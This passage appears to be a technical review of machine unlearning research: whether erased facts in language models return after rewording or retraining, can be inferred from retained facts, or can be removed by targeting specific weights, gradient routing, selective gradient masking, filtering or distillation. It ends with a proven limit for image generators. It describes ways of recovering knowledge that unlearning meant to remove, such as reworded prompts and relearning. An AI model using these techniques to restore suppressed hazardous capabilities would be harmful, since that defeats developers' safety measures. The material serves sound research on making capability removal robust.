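If unlearning only suppresses answers, the facts that were easiest to recall before unlearning should leak most afterwards. Shah, Hu and Le (2025) tested this in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* with questions about Harry Potter and US senators, on four models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights. They measured entanglement in the source texts rather than inside the model, and a question scored high if it named people and things closely connected to the main figures.

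Before unlearning, the models answered high-scoring questions correctly more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. Training on generic replacement answers weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33. Gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs made it negative, between −0.14 and −0.25, so better-connected facts now tended to leak less often.

Shah and colleagues conclude that training a model to give replacement answers leaves intact the pathway it uses to retrieve the original fact, while gradient ascent damages that pathway. Crosstalk between facts could cause this damage, and it would most affect facts with many close neighbours.

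To test for a causal effect, the researchers reworded questions to raise or lower their scores. Raising the score increased correct answers from 11% to 69% in models trained on replacement answers, but reduced them from 13% to 4% in models trained with gradient ascent. This fits their account, although naming more people in a question may also give away part of the answer. But after gradient ascent, the style of wording with the highest average score raised recall by 5 to 17 percentage points for all four models on both subjects, which fits less well because a negative effect of entanglement should lower recall.

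So the study leaves open how connections between facts affect leakage, but it shows that a model that seems to have lost an answer under one wording can still give it under another, as in the Paris example.

### Working out what was erased

Inference can't explain the facts Deeb and Roger brought back, because nobody can deduce an invented person's birthday from other people's birthdays. But much useful knowledge can be inferred from other knowledge. In a simple case, Siddiqui and colleagues found that an image classifier could recognise a typical picture of an aeroplane it had never seen, so erasing typical pictures made almost no difference.

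*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses invented families to study how an erased fact can be deduced from facts the model still knows. To forget that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child, a model must also forget either that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross or that Xavier is Camila's husband. Otherwise, anyone who gets both facts from the model can work out the erased one. Wu, Yadav and colleagues call it "deep unlearning" when the remaining facts no longer imply the erased one.

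One study tested four unlearning methods on 400 family relationships and 48 rules for deriving one relationship from another. For more than half of the facts, a search found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts whose removal would keep the erased fact from being deduced. The study scored each method on the set it had removed most completely. Even so, when erasing a single relationship, the methods either left it deducible or destroyed more than 20% of unrelated facts.

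Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried this on much larger models, with real knowledge about the Harry Potter novels. They searched for chains of facts that lead to each of 100 target facts, such as the shared parents that make two characters siblings. They then erased either the targets alone, the targets with every supporting fact they had found, or the targets with a small selection that breaks every chain. The table shows the results for gradient ascent, on a scale to 1:

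| What was erased | Qwen3.5-27B: chains weakened | Qwen3.5-27B: nearby facts unchanged | Gemma 4 31B: chains weakened | Gemma 4 31B: nearby facts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.96 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Targets and selected supporting facts | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

Erasing only the targets had already weakened most of Qwen's chains, so spillover can sometimes help by damaging the facts from which a model could infer the answer. That damage wasn't enough, however, especially in Gemma. Erasing everything that supports a target broke the chains more thoroughly but also damaged much more nearby knowledge.

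Gemma's score of zero probably exaggerates the loss. Its score on a reasoning test also fell to zero, while its general knowledge hardly changed, so it may have stopped answering some questions in the required format.

The selection became less effective with more targets. For Qwen, the average score for weakened chains across five methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that their search probably found a smaller share of the chains for the additional targets, which is a simpler explanation than a limit on memory capacity.

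Dangerous skills are harder to isolate than family relationships. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that a model could rebuild an erased skill from harmless knowledge, for example by combining basic programming concepts to work out how to exploit a security flaw. Much of this knowledge is also dual-use, with both harmful and beneficial purposes. A model that no longer understands security flaws may fail to avoid them in its own code. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) similarly argues that erasing all high school chemistry to prevent dangerous inferences would probably remove far too much.

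These arguments do not measure how often models rebuild erased skills. Still, the problem is likely to grow as models get better at reasoning, because they will need fewer stored facts to reach the same conclusion.

Unlearning is usually defined as making a model behave like one trained without the forget set. That model could also infer the erased facts from the retain set, so an unlearned model that does so still meets the definition. This may be acceptable when the purpose is to delete someone's personal data, which Barez and colleagues consider the most promising use of unlearning, but it is not enough when the purpose is to remove a capability.

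### Where capacity comes in

Capacity theory gives little support to the idea that knowledge returns because models are full. Removing a pair from a linear memory requires no free space and reduces crosstalk for the remaining pairs. At 20 bits each, the 785 facts in one of Deeb and Roger's sets contain less than 16,000 bits, while a model of that size can probably hold about 16 billion bits.

Redirection fits the theory better. In Parisi's network, old memories fade because new ones compete for the same limited weights. Where there is little competition, an old trace can survive indefinitely. But a surviving trace doesn't prove that a model has spare capacity, since Hopfield found traces of old patterns even in a network holding far more than it could recall. The relearning tests are therefore strong evidence for redirection but only weak evidence for spare capacity. Storage capacity has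 no direct bearing on inference.

If fullness were the main cause, larger models with the same training should be easier to clean. The available comparisons are mixed:

| Study | Models | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Two Llama 3.2 models, 1 and 3 billion weights | More returned in the larger model after gradient ascent, less after negative preference optimisation, about the same after RMU |
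| Goel and colleagues | Several sizes | Similar pattern of leftover information |
| Shah and colleagues | Four models, 2.7 to 13 billion weights | Rewording recovered relatively less in larger models for Harry Potter, but relatively more for senators after one of the two methods |
| Wu and colleagues | Four models, up to 8 billion weights | Larger models did better at deep unlearning |

Only the last result clearly favours larger models, and those four models also differ in design and training data. Wu and colleagues attribute the advantage to a better understanding of the facts, not to spare capacity. More importantly, none of these studies measured how much of the models' capacity was already in use.

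A direct test would be to train models of several sizes on the same facts, erase the same subset to the same degree, and compare how much of the erased knowledge returns. Another would be to take a model with erased facts and keep teaching it new ones until it reached its capacity. If unused space protects the old traces, the erased facts should be recoverable at first and disappear as the model fills up.

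## How precisely knowledge can be removed

If ordinary unlearning mostly hides an answer, a natural remedy is to find the weights that hold the answer and change only those. Attempts to do this in models that are already trained have produced conflicting results. Researchers have had more success when they decided before training which weights should hold the knowledge.

### Finding the right weights in a finished model

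*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of choosing which weights to change, using facts about which of three sports an athlete plays. As in the Michael Jordan example, certain MLP layers look up the sport, and other components then extract it for the answer. Causal tracing measures effects on the answer, so it tends to pick out the extraction stage. Guo and colleagues instead targeted the lookup layers, which they identified as those where a simple classifier quickly got better at reading the sport from the model's activations.

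Researchers fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion weights to assign the wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes. On multiple-choice questions about these athletes, edits to the lookup layers produced the new answer more often than edits to any other choice of weights, by more than 40%. The researchers then retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the forgotten information came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. But this was the only task on which the methods differed in how much the models relearned. With scattered facts from CounterFact, the old answers didn't return, regardless of which weights the researchers had changed.

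Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested whether even perfect knowledge of the location would help. They used TOFU, the questions about invented authors, and controlled where the model stored the answers:

1. Train the model on the 90% of the questions that it should keep.
2. Choose 10% of the MLP neurons at random, and teach the model the remaining answers by changing only those neurons' output vectors.
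3. Unlearn these answers by changing either the same output vectors or an equally large random set elsewhere.

The score combined forgetting and retention over the whole course of unlearning, with a maximum of 1. Across four unlearning methods and two models, the average scores for the right and the wrong weights differed by at most 0.007, less than the variation between runs. The right weights scored higher in four of the eight comparisons, as expected by chance. In a separate test, three published methods for locating knowledge all scored slightly lower than a random choice.

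*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026), a testbed for unlearning methods, continued the training of two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on a mixture of ordinary text and personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and driver's licence numbers. The researchers divided these people into six groups and let each group's details change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Three groups formed the forget set and three the retain set, so the researchers knew which weights an unlearning method ought to change.

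The researchers measured precision as the probability that a weight from the right set shows more signs of unlearning than a weight from outside it. Changing weights indiscriminately gives 0.5. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing methods reached 0.515, even though the researchers scored each method's changes in the way that suited it best. That method, a variant of negative preference optimisation, still suppressed the addresses well.

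Boglioni and colleagues also applied simple gradient ascent, combined with training on the retain set, to the correct weights only. This erased the targeted information and preserved the rest at least as well as the other methods did. The researchers then retrained all the models on other people's details and prompted the models 200 times for each erased person. The model changed only in the correct weights leaked the fewest email addresses, but it did no better than the best existing method on phone and licence numbers. The larger model leaked no phone numbers after erasure with another method.

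### Why the results disagree

Lee and colleagues measured what a model answers after unlearning, while the advantage in *LACUNA* showed most clearly when someone tried to recover the data. A transformer adds up the outputs of its parts, so weights anywhere in the model can cancel an answer. Suppose one group of neurons adds 1 × Paris to the residual stream. Unlearning can delete that contribution, or it can train another group to add −1 × Paris. The second change leaves the original contribution in place, so relearning may bring the answer back.

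The final experiment by Lee and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained the MLP layers to reproduce the outputs of a model that had never seen the forget set, and changing the wrong weights worked about as well as changing the right ones. A model can therefore match such outputs, even layer by layer, without changes to the weights that store the fact.

*LACUNA* doesn't fully settle whether targeting the correct weights caused the better resistance, because the method with access to those weights also used a different objective from its competitors. A cleaner comparison would apply the same objective to the correct weights and to an equally large random set, as Lee and colleagues did.

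The best place to change a model may also depend on the unlearning method. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) taught a model artificial facts through known sets of weights. They located the facts almost perfectly, scoring 0.981 on the scale used in *LACUNA*. But the storage location was the better place to intervene for only 17 of 36 facts. Small added matrices (LoRA) gave the better result for 35 of the 36, so where a fact was stored had almost no bearing on where it was better to intervene. In another test, Qian and colleagues chose equally large sets of weights for two closely related unlearning objectives. Only about 14% of all the weights chosen for either objective were chosen for both.

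The benefit of locating knowledge also depends on how many weights a method may change. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compared located parts of a model with random parts of the same size, using the WMDP questions. When the method could change only a few components, changing the located parts usually reduced accuracy much more than changing random ones, but this advantage shrank as the method was allowed to change more. Lee and colleagues allowed changes to 10% of neurons, which may have been enough for a random set to work.

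Some evidence suggests that knowledge can be removed by deleting the vectors that store it. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, examined the weights of two models and identified hundreds of vectors that each encode a particular concept. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their effect while the model was running. Deleting the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts. But this only works for knowledge stored in an identifiable vector, and many facts may not be stored that way.

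### Giving the knowledge its own weights

Training normally lets every example change every weight. Gradient routing restricts this, so that chosen examples change only chosen weights, which a developer can later delete. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, used it on language models in three steps:

1. **Expand.** Add new neurons to some of the layers.
2. **Route.** Train the model from scratch on all the text. For selected words in the forget set, reduce or even reverse the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, so that mainly the new neurons learn from them.
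3. **Ablate.** Delete the new neurons, then train briefly on retained text to repair the damage.

One test of routing used children's stories and a model of 28 million weights. The forget set contained every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about 20% of the total. To imitate incomplete labels, the researchers treated some of these stories as part of the retain set. Routing then removed more of the knowledge than filtering the labelled stories out of the training data, even after retraining on 64 forest stories. But it also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed. With complete labels, filtering resisted retraining best, and routing did no better than RMU after accounting for the general damage routing caused.

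Routing tolerates missing labels because of an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. The new neurons still take part when the model reads an unlabelled forest story. If they already help predict the next word, the remaining error is smaller, and the other weights have less to learn. The delta rule has the same property, since it writes only what is still missing. A design that sent each story through only one of two separate modules showed no absorption. The module for forests never processed the unlabelled forest stories, so the other module had to learn them.

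In a larger test, on a model with 700 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons at first harmed the model's predictions on ordinary text more than on text about dangerous biology. After brief training on ordinary text and then on two of the biology texts, the loss on biology was still 0.182 above its original level, compared with 0.032 for ordinary text. This means the model typically gave the right next token a probability 17% lower than before on biology and 3% lower on ordinary text. Most of the difference remained when the researchers left out the 20 routed tokens, so the neurons had absorbed more than those words.

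### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the method to reduce the damage from deletion. Their version, selective gradient masking, is the technique that Wybitul and colleagues later used to vary entanglement. It reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer and treats each piece of text in one of three ways:

| Text | During prediction | Weights that change |
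|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | The model uses all its weights | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as something else | The reserved weights are zero | Only the others |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | The model uses all its weights | All of them |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The second row of the table prepares the model for this, because there the model is trained to predict text without those weights. The method lets the error signal pass through the whole network as usual and blocks only the final update to the protected weights. Earlier gradient routing blocked the signal itself, which changed how other weights learned.

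Shilov and colleagues tested how well the method tolerates wrong labels, using stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model knew roughly as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English and 965,000 Spanish tokens. The Spanish knowledge left outside the reserved weights was therefore equivalent to training on less than 1% of the unlabelled text. This share fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. With filtering, all the knowledge in unlabelled text stays in the model.

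For a more realistic test, they removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. They compared masking with a weak filter, which leaves out biology articles, and a strict filter, which also leaves out medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences. At equal performance on general text, masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. On the neighbouring subjects, the masked model finished between the two filtered models. Articles on medicine contain some biology along with other useful knowledge, and masking kept part of that useful knowledge while absorbing some of the biology.

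The cost was modest. The model did slightly worse on general text, as if it had trained with 5% to 6% less computing power. Shilov and colleagues then trained each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until its performance on biology matched that of a model with nothing removed:

| Method | Training steps needed | Biology text needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million tokens |
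| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million tokens |

A model that never learned biology has to learn it from scratch, and after masking, the model needed about as much text to relearn it as the filtered models did. Its weaker general performance may explain a little of this. When Shilov and colleagues stopped training a weakly filtered model early, so that the two models were equally good at general text, they relearned biology at the same pace in the later stages.

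These models are thousands of times smaller than the largest current ones, and too small to answer questions about dangerous biology. The experiments therefore measured how well the models predict text, not what someone could do with them. Biology also made up nearly 4% of the training text, probably much more than the share of dangerous material in ordinary training data.

### Filtering and starting again

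Filtering is simpler than masking because it leaves the training procedure unchanged. According to Shilov and colleagues, the 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and others, found that retraining restores removed knowledge less easily in filtered models than in unlearned ones. But choosing what to leave out is difficult. That paper's filter for hazardous biology catches 98% of the hazardous text, but only 44% of the text it flags is hazardous, and it removes over 8% of the training data. If the 44% also holds for the removed text, then the filter removed harmless text amounting to at least 4% of the training data.

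Filtering and masking both require a developer to choose before training which knowledge to target. Masking produces two models from one training run, one with the reserved weights and one without, while filtering would take two runs. A developer could give the complete model to trusted researchers and release the other to the public.

Another option starts from a model that has already learned the unwanted knowledge. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) proposes unlearning first and then training a fresh model to imitate the unlearned one. The Paris example suggests why this should help. If one group of neurons adds 1 × Paris and another adds −1 × Paris, the fresh model learns only from their sum, which is zero, so it has no hidden trace to recover. But if the unlearned model still answers "Paris" to a reworded question, the fresh model can learn that answer too. It can also inherit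 any damage that unlearning did to other knowledge, and the developer has to pay to train a second model.

### A limit proved for image generators

Even a perfect method may be unable to separate knowledge that overlaps. The nearest thing to a general proof concerns image generators. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, studied what happens to neighbouring concepts, such as donkeys, when a developer removes a concept such as horses. They represent each concept by a region, made up of the activations at one layer for all prompts that produce a picture of it. Four quantities then describe the problem:

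- κ is the share of the target's region, including a margin around it, that overlaps with the regions of other concepts.
- ε is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target.
- γ is the limit on how far the activations for other concepts may move on average.
- L is the greatest rate at which the probability of drawing a concept can change as the activations move.

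The theorem states that

γ ≥ κ (1 − ε) / L

The proof starts from a prompt that always produced a horse before the edit. After the edit, the probability of a horse may be at most ε, so it must fall by at least 1 − ε. By the definition of L, the activations must then move by at least (1 − ε)/L. The activations for other concepts' prompts in the overlap must move as well. If these prompts make up a share κ of all the other prompts, the average movement is at least κ(1 − ε)/L.

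Wang and colleagues estimated L at about 0.174 for the image generator Stable Diffusion. At that value, reducing the target's probability to 5% would require a movement of about 5.5. Based on their estimates of κ, removing dogs would move other concepts by at least 4.9 on average (κ = 0.89), and removing castles would move them by at least 1.5 on average (κ = 0.27).

The result depends on three assumptions. First, nearby activations must give similar probabilities of drawing a concept, both before and after the edit, so that L exists. Second, the edit must move every activation in the target's region by at least some minimum distance, and the proof extends this assumption to the margin around the region. Third, at least a fraction κ of prompts about other concepts must land in the overlap.

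Wang and colleagues checked the first assumption by varying prompts in the unedited model, but the proof requires it to hold for the same prompt before and after an edit. The third assumption is harder to accept because, for the horse, it requires 81% of the prompts (the estimated κ) to land in the overlap. The experiments use the horse and 64 other concepts, seven of which count as its neighbours. If prompts about all 64 are equally common and only those seven overlap with the horse, at most 11% of the prompts can land in the overlap. The argument is more plausible for the average damage to close neighbours than for the average damage to all the other concepts.

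The experiments do show a conflict between removal and retention. Wang and colleagues ran thirteen methods on five concepts in Stable Diffusion. None both removed more than 90% of the pictures of the target and preserved more than 80% of the original accuracy on its neighbours, averaged over the five. The most thorough method, STEREO, removed 99.8% but preserved only 18%. The damage also grew with the estimated overlap:

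| Concept removed by STEREO | Estimated κ | Accuracy on neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32% |
| Cat | 0.77 | 28% |
| Horse | 0.81 | 15% |
| Bear | 0.82 | 14% |
| Dog | 0.89 | 2% |

The trend was weaker for five further concepts. Averaged over four methods, preservation fell only from 65% to 59% as κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83. The estimate of κ also depends on the step of image generation at which it is measured. For castles, it was 0.77 at an earlier step and 0.27 at the step used in the table. The ranking of the concepts by κ changed less than the values did.

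A theorem about language models would need regions that represent facts instead of objects in a picture. It would depend heavily on the choice of layer and token. Questions about DiCaprio's citizenship and his language share the same activations at the token "DiCaprio" but need different answers, so no finite L would work there. The activations at the end of the question might behave better, but nobody has shown that the assumptions hold for them. The bound also limits only how far activations move, and they can move without changing any answer.

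The earlier derivation of minimum spillover from the load n/d needs fewer assumptions, but it applies only to edits to a single matrix and doesn't cover later layers. Neither result gives the minimum damage caused by removing a fact from a whole language model.

### One fact, one person or a whole field

How precisely knowledge can be removed depends heavily on the target. An isolated fact, such as an invented person's birthday, is the easiest to define, because it contains few bits and no other fact implies it. In Deeb and Roger's relearning tests, such birthdays were much easier to remove than facts from the original training, perhaps because the model had learned those facts from many documents. Masking and filtering are rarely practical for a single fact, since a developer would have to know in advance that it was unwanted and find every sentence that states it.

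Removing a person means removing many facts that share a key at the person's name. One change at that key affects all of them, which can help, but it is a disadvantage if the model should forget someone's address and remember their profession. Other people's details are also hard to preserve because they take the same form. In preliminary tests for *LACUNA*, some methods did poorly when the forget and retain sets contained the same kind of detail, so Boglioni and colleagues always paired different kinds, such as email addresses to forget and birth cities to keep. A real request to delete one person's email address would probably be harder than their test, because the model would have to preserve many other email addresses.

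A whole field of expertise has no clear boundary, and its facts support each other. Guo and colleagues saw this on a small scale when they changed the sport of every basketball player in their data to golf. Retraining the model on the original sport of half of the players also restored it for the other half, no matter which weights they had edited. They don't count this as a failure of unlearning, because a model can reasonably generalise from half of the players to the rest. Relearning could spread in the same way in biology or computer security. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing an ability may necessarily harm others entangled with it, and claim only that routing could improve the trade-off.

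Masking and filtering are better suited to removing a field than a single fact or a person, because a classifier can recognise much of the text about a field before training. After either method, someone can still put the missing information into the prompt, and a model that reasons well may be able to use it. Shilov and colleagues report that filtered models are vulnerable to this and expect the same of models trained with masking.
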